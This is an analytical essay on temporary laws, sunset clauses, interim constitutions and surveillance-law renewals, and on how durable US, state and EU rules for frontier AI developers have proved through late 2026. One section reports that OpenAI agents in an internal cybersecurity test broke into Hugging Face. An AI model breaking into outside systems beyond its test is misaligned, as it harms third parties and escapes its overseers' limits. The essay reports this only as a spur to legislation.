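Drafters can make a rule temporary instead of making it harder to repeal. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. An interim constitution governs only until a country adopts a final one. Both leave the lasting decision to successors, which answers part of the objection to binding them. But successors may renew a temporary rule with little thought, or lose one that most of them wanted to keep.

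End dates are an old device. Gersen (2007) notes in *Temporary Legislation* that by the mid-1770s most American colonial legislatures had committees to report on temporary laws that needed renewal. The United States Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit because it would force Congress to reconsider regularly whether the country needed an army, and would give the opposition a chance to warn the public.

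### How an end date changes the bargain

A temporary law is worth less to its supporters and costs its opponents less, so the two sides can agree more easily. Suppose a law brings its supporters a benefit of v each year, and they value each later year's benefit at a fraction δ of the year before. In Gersen's simplest case, where nobody repeals or renews anything, a permanent law is worth

v / (1 − δ)

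and a law that lasts n years is worth

v (1 − δⁿ) / (1 − δ)

Suppose a law is worth 10 a year to its supporters, and they value each year 10 per cent less than the one before. A permanent law is then worth 100 to them, and a four-year law about 34. The end date reduces opponents' losses in the same way, so they have less reason to fight the law. In 2025, for example, supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws offered to cut its length from ten years to five to win votes. But if both sides see a 50 per cent chance that a later legislature will make the four-year law permanent, its value rises to about 67, and the end date is a much smaller concession.

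An end date also means that a law's supporters have to pass it again to keep it, rather than just block its repeal. Opponents can usually wait until the law comes up for renewal, although Congress repealed the five-year Bankruptcy Act of 1800 after only three years. Gersen concludes that temporary laws could take more or less political effort overall than permanent ones.

The renewal vote also lets legislators decide again with more information. Gersen expects this to help most with new risks, because people may overestimate a danger just after a disaster. Companies also have more reason to be honest with legislators who will vote on the same law again in a few years. Gersen admits the advantage could disappear if legislators examine a law less carefully because it is temporary.

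In *Lasting Legislation* (2011), Kysar doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. If she is right, Romano's proposal that crisis laws should expire would produce more votes but not necessarily better laws. In *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (2015), Jason Oh argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent law that would otherwise apply, not on the temporary policy itself. A good temporary law could therefore lapse because enough of them find the permanent law tolerable.

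### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs was more pessimistic about temporary powers. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that American government expanded in each major crisis of the twentieth century and shrank afterwards, but not to the size it would have been without the crisis. He called this a ratchet. Some of the growth was in legal authority that officials could reuse. In 1933, for example, Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a 1917 law controlling trade with wartime enemies.

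An end date on the 1917 law would have forced Roosevelt to ask Congress first, but Congress might well have agreed, since it approved his action within days. Higgs also thought crises changed what people would accept from government, and an end date can't reverse that. A more recent article, *After the sunset*, similarly argues that a temporary law can keep influencing people's behaviour after it expires.

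The ratchet is hard to test because nobody can observe how government would have grown without the crisis. Individual powers are easier to track, and those in the American surveillance laws passed after 2001 are well documented.

### The USA PATRIOT Act

The Bush administration wanted permanent surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Members of the House, including the Republican majority leader, Dick Armey, worried about civil liberties and insisted on end dates. The USA PATRIOT Act therefore set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. Many others were permanent, including one that made it easier for the FBI to use national security letters, which demand customer records from companies without a judge's approval.

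The renewal debate took up much of 2005. In December, the New York Times revealed that the government had been monitoring some Americans' international calls without warrants, and the Senate refused to end debate on the renewal bill. Congress passed short extensions and finished the bill in March 2006. The bill made fourteen provisions permanent and extended the other two through the end of 2009. One allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. The other, section 215, let the FBI obtain business records and other items with a secret court order.

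The 2006 law also let companies challenge section 215 orders in court and required the Justice Department's inspector general to audit national security letters. The first audit, in 2007, found widespread misuse. Congress had never set an end date for the letters, but other powers were due to expire, and critics could add the audit requirement to the bill that renewed them.

The next renewals were much less useful. In May 2006 the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted that section 215 allowed the government to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Congress renewed the section several times between 2009 and 2011 without changing it. The government had given Congress a classified description of the programme, but some members never saw it, and those who did couldn't discuss it publicly. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked the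 programme in 2013. At the next deadline, in June 2015, Congress let the provisions lapse briefly and then restored them with a ban on bulk collection. The 2015 deadline was useful because legislators and voters knew about the programme by then.

The two provisions lapsed again on 15 March 2020, when the House and Senate couldn't agree on changes. The Senate passed its version by 80 votes to 16 in May, but President Trump threatened a veto and the House abandoned its vote. The FBI could still use the old powers in investigations that had begun before the lapse. Five years later, Congress had not restored the provisions.

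Higgs's ratchet theory fits part of this history, since fourteen emergency powers became permanent. But some were fairly uncontroversial, such as sharing information between criminal and intelligence investigators, so making them permanent wasn't necessarily a failure of review. The ban on bulk collection and the 2020 lapse fit the theory less well.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The government also collects messages that Americans exchange with these targets. At each recent renewal, Congress has argued about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans'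 messages.

Congress has often renewed Section 702 under time pressure. The annual defence bill extended it to April 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension*, 2024). That April the House rejected a warrant requirement on a 212 to 212 tie. The Senate took up the bill hours before the deadline, and leaders told members to reject every amendment so that the section wouldn't lapse. The Senate rejected the warrant amendment by 50 votes to 42. These details come from EIN Presswire's *With the Passage of RISAA, FISA 702 Reform Has Been Delayed*, an article by campaigners for the amendment, who say many senators voted no only because of the deadline. House leaders had to limit the renewal to two years to get it passed.

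The 2024 law turned the FBI's internal rules for approving searches into legal requirements. The FBI searched for Americans' data 119,383 times in 2022 and 7,413 times in 2025. The law didn't cause the whole decline, because searches had already fallen by about half in 2023. The approaching deadline may have contributed, because the FBI had good reason to correct its conduct before Congress voted.

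When the deadline returned in April 2026, Congress postponed it twice, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026). The House voted to renew Section 702 until 2029, but in a bill that also banned a central bank digital currency. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that on 5 June the Senate refused to take up that bill by 52 votes to 47. Trump had meanwhile chosen Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to extend Section 702 until he withdrew Pulte, and the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, according to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026).

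Section 702 expired on 12 June. Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* reports that this was the first time in nearly two decades that Congress had missed the deadline. Collection continued because a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The surveillance court reportedly approved a one-year order in March 2026, so collection can probably continue until 17 March 2027. Without a new law, the government would then generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

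Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, warned that companies might challenge the orders and interrupt collection. A precedent favours the government, because the surveillance court ruled in 2008 that orders issued under an earlier law remained in force after it expired. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, later told Congress that collection hadn't fallen substantially.

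After Democrats won both chambers in November, supporters of Section 702 tried to renew it before the new Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to add the renewal to the defence bill. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, supports the section and expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups objected that using the defence bill would avoid a proper debate and vote. Section 702 was still lapsed on 4 December.

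### Interim constitutions

Ozan Varol made a similar case for expiring constitutions in *Temporary Constitutions* (2014). He argued that rival groups that can't settle everything can agree on a short-term text, wait for tensions to ease and correct their mistakes in the final version. In later work he warned that temporary clauses tend to stay because people become attached to existing arrangements, even when the benefits of changing them would outweigh the drawbacks.

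In *Interim Constitutions*, a paper for International IDEA, Zulueta-Fülscher (2015) identified 30 interim constitutions adopted since 1990. By September 2015, 18 had led to a final constitution, three had led only to another interim one, and nine were still in force. The 21 that had ended lasted 3.5 years on average. That average excludes the constitutions that were slowest to be replaced, such as Eritrea's of 1992. Including the nine still in force, with their years counted up to 2015, raises the average to about 4.2 years, and adding their later years would raise it further.

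About a third of the 30 interim constitutions set no deadline for adopting a final one. Where there was a deadline, countries missed it about a fifth of the time. Temporary choices often became permanent. Countries that replaced an interim text rarely switched between a federal and a unitary state, or between a presidential and a parliamentary system. This fits Varol's warning, but the parties may still have wanted what they had agreed a few years earlier.

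#### South Africa

South Africa's negotiators set end dates for some promises and made others lasting. In 1992 Joe Slovo, the chairman of the Communist Party and an ally of the African National Congress (ANC), proposed "sunset clauses" to reassure the white government, including compulsory power-sharing for a fixed period. The interim constitution of 1993 gave the larger parties a right to cabinet posts until 1999, and this right ended as planned.

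The interim text also contained 34 principles for the final constitution. The parliament elected in 1994 had two years to write that constitution and needed a two-thirds majority to adopt it. The ANC had won almost 63 per cent of the vote, so it needed support from other parties. If parliament couldn't reach two-thirds, there would be a referendum and, if that failed, a new election. No party could therefore keep the interim constitution in force just by refusing to agree.

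Parliament adopted a draft in May 1996, but the new Constitutional Court had to check it against the principles and rejected it in September. Among other faults, the draft gave the provinces too little power and let a simple majority remove two watchdogs, the Public Protector and the Auditor-General. Parliament raised that majority to two-thirds, and the court approved the revised text in December. The Public Protector later investigated public spending on President Jacob Zuma's private home, and in 2016 the Constitutional Court ordered him to repay part of it.

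South Africa's constitutional principles could bind the ANC because it had accepted them before the election and a court could enforce them before the final constitution took effect. Bangladesh's July Charter had no similar check, so the winning party could reject parts of it. South Africa's largest parties also still needed each other in 1996, and a court alone might not have restrained a winning party that didn't need its rivals.

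#### Nepal

Nepal's interim constitution of January 2007 followed a ten-year civil war. In 2008 voters elected a Constituent Assembly of 601 members, which had two years to write the final text. The assembly extended its deadline four times, mostly because the parties disagreed about the new federal provinces, and then dissolved in May 2012 without adopting a constitution. A second assembly, elected in 2013, also missed its deadline. An earthquake killed almost 9,000 people in April 2015, and the largest parties reached a deal that June. The assembly adopted the final constitution in September.

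The interim constitution stayed in force for more than eight years, including a period with no assembly at all. Missing a deadline was therefore less damaging to the parties than giving way on the provinces. Zulueta-Fülscher points out that avoiding a return to civil war during the delay was itself an achievement. The final text was still divisive. Parties from the southern plains boycotted the vote on it, and dozens of people died in the protests around its adoption.

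#### Iraq

Iraq kept closer to its timetable. Under the American-led occupation, a committee of ten men drafted the interim constitution, the Transitional Administrative Law, between January and March 2004. The law required a draft of the permanent constitution by 15 August 2005 and allowed a six-month extension. Under American pressure to keep to the schedule, the assembly used only a few extra days. Voters approved the constitution on 15 October. Zulueta-Fülscher argues that the tight deadlines largely excluded the Sunni community and contributed to the worsening violence.

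Much of the temporary system survived. The 2005 constitution annulled the interim law but kept its recognition of the Kurdistan regional government and its plan for settling the status of Kirkuk and other disputed areas. It gave that plan a new deadline of the end of 2007, but that deadline also passed without a settlement. Existing laws, including many orders issued by the occupation authority, remained in force until parliament changed them. The constitution also named the anti-corruption commission and the media regulator that the authority had founded in 2004. The authority had put inspectors general in the ministries too, and parliament didn't abolish those posts until 2019.

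The authority governed for only about 14 months, but its orders, unlike Bangladesh's ordinances, stayed in force unless the new parliament acted. Their survival didn't guarantee that the watchdogs could work safely. The first long-serving head of the anti-corruption commission fled Iraq in 2007 and told the United States Congress that 31 of his staff had been killed.

### When a deadline leads to a real review

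The effect of a deadline depends heavily on what happens if nobody acts. Suppose supporters of a surveillance power value it at 10, and opponents will renew it only with a warrant rule that lowers its value to supporters to 7. If the power would otherwise end tomorrow, supporters should accept the rule. If a transition clause extends the power for another nine months, they can refuse without losing anything immediately and seek a better deal. Section 702's supporters were in roughly this position in 2026. The clause prevented a sudden gap in intelligence, but it also moved the real deadline to March 2027.

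When a lapse would be very damaging, the threat of it can also prevent a review. In 2024 Senate leaders used the fear of losing Section 702 to stop amendments. Legislators could reduce this problem by scheduling votes on changes months before the end date and allowing a short extension only if those votes have taken place. They also need evidence that supporters of the rule don't control, such as the inspector general's audit of national security letters.

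American states' experience suggests that routine reviews can become a formality. About half the states adopted sunset laws for their agencies after 1976, but Gersen writes that these laws soon fell out of favour because the reviews were expensive and seemed to achieve little. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, finds better results where the threat of expiry is credible and renewal requires an active choice. His summary covers research he co-wrote, and he works for the Cicero Institute, which promotes deregulation, so independent studies would be useful.

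Accidental gaps are more likely when a renewal needs agreement from several people who are also fighting about something else, as Congress and Trump were over Pulte. Short terms also make gaps more likely because they require more renewals. If each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of passing, a rule with a five-year term has a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years, because it needs only one renewal. A rule with a two-year term needs four renewals and has about a 66 per cent chance. Drafters who want a disputed power reviewed often can give that power a short term and make the body that oversees it permanent.

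## Which rules for AI developers have lasted since 2023

Governments and companies have set rules for frontier AI developers through executive orders, an office not created by statute, company promises, state laws, a European regulation and a signed accord. By early December 2026, the earliest of the rules that a single person or company could cancel had all ended or changed, while the statutes that had taken effect were still in force.

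| Rule | Form and maker | Made | Changed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause pledge | Company policy, Anthropic | September 2023 | February 2026 | The policy continues without the pledge |
| Order on AI safety | Executive order, President Biden | October 2023 | January 2025 | Revoked, though later laws use its computing threshold |
| US AI Safety Institute | Office in the Commerce Department | November 2023 | June 2025 | Still testing models, under a new name and mission |
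| Colorado AI Act | State statute | May 2024 | May 2026 | A weaker law has replaced it |
| EU AI Act | EU regulation | August 2024 (in force) | July 2026 | Rules for general-purpose models apply, "high-risk" duties postponed |
| California SB 53 | State statute | September 2025 | No major change | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | State statute | December 2025 | Spring 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
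| Order against state AI laws | Executive order, President Trump | December 2025 | No major change | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | State statute | 2026 | No major change | On the books |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement, six companies and Trump | September 2026 | No major change | Two months old |

### Orders and an office without a statute

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report on the training and safety tests of their most powerful models. Trump campaigned on a promise to cancel the order and did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden issued it. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reports routine but hadn't finished it, so Trump avoided the slower process of repealing one.

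Legislators have kept using one phrase from the order since it was revoked, apparently because drafters in a hurry reuse existing text. Biden's staff defined the models they were worried about as those trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". California's legislators used the same words in 2025, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill to regulate frontier developers, uses them too. A Utah bill used the same number.

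The AI Safety Institute outlasted the order but lost its original purpose. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. Congress never passed a law establishing it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to resist foreign rules that he considered a burden on American companies. This is close to what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion. The office was easy to keep because its tests were voluntary and the new administration could use them.

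A June 2026 draft bill would have written CAISI into law with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Until Congress passes a similar bill, the next commerce secretary can rename CAISI again or close it.

Trump has since moved part of the way back towards Biden's policy. In early June 2026 he signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Biden's order, by contrast, required developers to report.

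### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. Nobody outside the company could enforce this promise. The policy's February 2026 version no longer commits the company to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The original promise lasted 29 months, about twice as long as Biden's order.

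Anthropic's promise to pause probably became harder to keep as it became more relevant. In 2023 the company's models were well below the level at which it expected to need a pause, so the promise was easy to keep. By 2026 a pause could have sent customers and investors to its rivals, while the main consequence of dropping the promise was still embarrassment. The people whom a pause was meant to protect had no contract with Anthropic or vote on its board that they could use to enforce the promise.

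California's SB 53 partly addresses this weakness. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that makes a major change to its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore punish a company for breaking its own rules, but it can't necessarily stop the company from weakening them.

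### Laws that took effect and laws that didn't

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information from a company, order it to withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

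The "high-risk" duties, which cover AI in areas such as hiring and credit, were due to start on the same day. In July the EU postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The amending law came into force six days before the original deadline. Companies had already worked under the rules for general-purpose models for a year, but nobody had been required to comply with the high-risk duties yet.

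Colorado changed its law at a similar stage. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people. The legislature first delayed its start from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued over the old law, but Colorado replaced it before any court ruled.

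A long delay before a law takes effect seems to put the law at risk, because opponents have time to organise and no official or company depends on it yet. But legislators also tend to give the longest delays to the most expensive duties, which businesses would fight anyway, so we can't separate the effects of delay and expense from the two examples alone.

The state laws on frontier developers are narrower. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill in 2024 and signed a weaker one, SB 53, a year later. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 shortly before the federal draft of June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

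Similar state laws can help each other last. A developer that has written a framework for California can use much of it in New York, and another state that copies the text adds little to the company's costs. This is the coordination effect that Arthur described. Their similarity also makes the laws easier to override, because Congress can override several of them with one clause.

A state bill can also fail before it becomes law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, that proposed public safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in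 the June primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, and he plans to bring the bill back.

### What followed the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and House members introduced two bills on frontier AI two days later.

The FRONTIER Act came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its printed text is timestamped the morning of 22 July and includes about 16 pages on emergency orders, so the drafters had almost certainly written most of it before OpenAI's disclosure. These orders would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days,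 and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding about the risk.

Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, used the break-in to argue for the bill, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The sponsors already had the bill's text, and the break-in gave them a better argument for it, much as WorldCom's disclosure helped Senator Sarbanes.

The other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test with a model OpenAI hadn't released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to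 others. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, so it is better suited to such a case.

Companies and the president could act without waiting for Congress. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Each company may find it harder to back out while the other keeps its promise, but if one withdraws, the other has an excuse to follow.

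On 29 September Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but is voluntary. An agreement between a few people also depends on them keeping their jobs. Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigned over a personal scandal on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the board.

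Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its members. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its first report is due after 120 days, about 1 February 2027. That report could lead to new rules, but the Force is no better protected from the next president than Biden's order was.

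By 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had passed no law on frontier developers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law only 35 days after WorldCom's disclosure, but its main bill had passed committee before that disclosure, and the president was willing to sign it. Trump, by contrast, still preferred to let developers police themselves.

### Preemption as a fight over lock-in

State laws become harder to remove as companies build compliance teams, officials gain experience and voters come to expect protection. The technology industry therefore has a reason to seek federal preemption before more states pass laws. Supporters of state regulation have a reason to oppose it, because a federal ban on state laws could also become hard to repeal.

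The first attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year ban in the 2025 budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. The margin overstates senators' support for state laws, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Another attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

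Trump then turned to executive power, issuing an order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws, including laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to override state law.

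A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but a lawsuit or the loss of federal money can make it harder for a state to keep one. Federal pressure may have influenced Colorado's decision, but it may not have been decisive, because the state's businesses and governor had wanted changes since 2024.

CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from companies adopting AI faster. The practical argument is stronger, because small companies could struggle to follow many different definitions and requirements. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025.

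#### Which bill has the three-year limit?

The Great American AI Act, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would have overridden state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that this provision would expire three years after enactment. The FRONTIER Act does not contain this three-year limit on preemption.

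Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no end date. It bars states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports, or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce their general laws.

People still confuse the June draft of the "Frontier AI Act" with the July bill. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a debate on 1 December in which Fiefia criticised a three-year provision in the Act, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His objection applies to the June draft, but the July bill would bind states in its three areas for more than three years.

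Under Gersen's formula, a narrow permanent ban can be worth more to its supporters than a broader temporary one. If they value each year 10 per cent less than the one before, a three-year ban worth 10 a year is worth about 27 in total, and a permanent ban worth only 2.7 a year would match it. Developers could therefore gain from replacing the June draft's three-year ban with the FRONTIER Act's permanent one, if the Act kept more than about a quarter of the draft's yearly value to them. This assumes that Congress would neither renew the three-year ban nor repeal the permanent one.

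The word "new" in Section 9 is unclear, and a court could read it as protecting existing state laws. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the July bill says the clause is aimed at statutes such as those of California, New York and Illinois. The bill also uses much of California's definition of a catastrophic risk, including the thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. California's wording could therefore become national law while the state loses much of its power to apply it.

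Another clause could weaken the federal rules over time. It would let a new under secretary of commerce raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that decide which models and companies the law covers. If better algorithms let companies train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models, and states couldn't fill the gap in the three areas.

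#### Trahan's change to a federal floor

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. This approach, called floor preemption, would let states add stricter rules. She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month.

When federal law is a floor, state law still protects residents of a strict state if federal enforcement stops. Suppose that over the next decade there is a 40 per cent chance that the federal government will stop enforcing its law, and the same chance that California will weaken its own. If federal law is a ceiling, Californians have a 40 per cent chance of losing protection. With a floor, they lose it only if both events happen, and the chance of that is 16 per cent if the two are unrelated. The real figure would be higher, because the same companies lobby both governments. State attorneys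 general provide a similar backup for the CFPB under the Dodd-Frank Act.

The disadvantage is that companies would still face different rules in different states, and courts might have to decide which state laws were "more protective". Developers would also have less reason to support a strong federal law if it gave them no relief from state laws. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, argued in the December debate for a consistent national standard. EPIC's Alan Butler answered that Congress could achieve much of that consistency by matching the strongest state protections.

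Trahan and Obernolte argued in a June article that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte hadn't signed on to the November changes and that Trahan may proceed without him. The new version would protect state laws better, but by Trahan and Obernolte's own standard it might be less durable as a federal law.

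### The election and the committee dispute

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll is weak evidence of support for any particular bill, because people can dislike a nearby data centre without having a view on safety audits.

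The new majorities make the House more likely to pass a bill that treats federal standards as a floor. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, says he would reject one that treats them as a ceiling. In the Senate, Democrats will generally need four Republicans to end debate. Trump remains president until January 2029, so a new federal law will probably need his signature. To override a veto, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. All three speakers in the December debate doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

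The existing bills will also lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that Obernolte and Trahan split the June draft into 11 bills because a single bill might have had to go through eight House committees. In July, the House Science Committee approved the parts it received, but none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte had hoped that Congress could combine his bills and vote on them in December.

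This is the practical case for a special AI committee. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but Chuck Schumer, whom Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, hadn't taken a position.

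A committee's members and staff could defend AI rules inside Congress, because they would know the subject and want their work to last. The committee would also give companies one obvious place to lobby. A House select committee normally expires with each Congress, so its supporters would need to persuade the House to renew it every two years.

### What it would take to undo each rule

Many people could object to a rule's repeal, but fewer could stop it. The table shows separately how hard each rule is to formally reverse, who would defend it, and how insulated it is.

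| Rule | Reversal cost | Constituency | Insulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive orders and the Super Intelligence Force | Very low: a president's signature | Officials and groups that use them | None against a president |
| CAISI | Low: a decision by the commerce secretary | Developers that want tests, and members of both parties | None in statute |
| Company pledges and the accord | Low: a company's decision, with some embarrassment | Safety-minded staff, and rivals that made the same promise | None in law |
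| State frontier laws | Moderate: a state law or federal preemption | State officials, safety groups, and companies that already comply | Good against a president, weak against Congress |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | High: the Commission must propose a change, then Parliament and member states must agree | EU officials, and companies that have adapted | Strong against any one government |
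| A federal ceiling, if Congress passes one | High: a new federal law | Large developers | No end date to force a new vote |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models look the hardest to remove. But the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties in November 2025, and the delay was in force about eight months later, so even a complicated procedure can work quickly when the main institutions agree. The Commission both proposes changes to the law and enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so it could also leave the text alone and enforce it weakly.

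The survival of California's law depends more on Congress than on the state legislature. The legislature has little obvious reason to repeal a law it passed recently, but a single clause in a federal law could stop the state's attorney general from enforcing it. A large developer might also come to prefer keeping the law. Once it has paid to comply, its remaining costs are small, while a smaller rival that grows past the law's revenue threshold would have to start complying from scratch. Support from large developers would help the law survive, though perhaps for reasons legislators didn't intend.

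A federal ceiling would be hard to reverse from its first day. Developers would also defend it, because it would immediately save them money. The public would benefit more slowly from the federal audits and reports, and only if the government enforced them. If a later government neglected the audits, the ban on state rules would remain.

### How little three years can show

These cases do not give a reliable estimate of the yearly risk that such a law will be repealed. By 4 December, the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws had existed for a combined 2.6 years or so, counting Illinois from the legislature's vote, and none had ended. Even if each law had a 30 per cent risk of repeal per year, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of seeing no repeal in that time. With a 10 per cent risk, the chance would be about 76 per cent, so the record so far fits either risk fairly well.

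Adding Colorado's law, which was replaced after two years, gives four laws with one replacement in about 4.6 combined years, or a yearly risk of just over 20 per cent. A single case shouldn't change the result so much, and Colorado's law may not belong in the group because it wasn't mainly about frontier developers.

The laws also haven't faced the harder tests. New York's hasn't taken effect, and California won't get a new governor until January 2027. If AI offices resemble the American agencies that Carpenter and Lewis studied, their risk of closure will rise for several years before it falls. Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute did face a hostile successor. Trump revoked the order within a day of taking office, and within five months his government gave the institute a new name and purpose.

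## How an oversight body for AI developers could be set up after a shock

A serious AI accident could give lawmakers a chance to create an oversight body, just as corporate scandals and the collapse of governments have given others a chance to create new institutions. But the developer responsible would probably still be in business immediately afterward, with its engineers, lawyers and money.

### Where the comparison with states fails

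When a regime falls, the people who blocked reform lose their posts. An AI accident wouldn't remove anyone from office, and companies that had opposed regulation could go on opposing it. The opportunity for reform would look more like the one after Enron's collapse than the one after Tunisia's revolution. Legislators would still write the rules, so they would probably reuse old drafts and drop measures that nobody defends. But the 19-year median life of a constitution is no basis for estimating how long an AI regulator would last.

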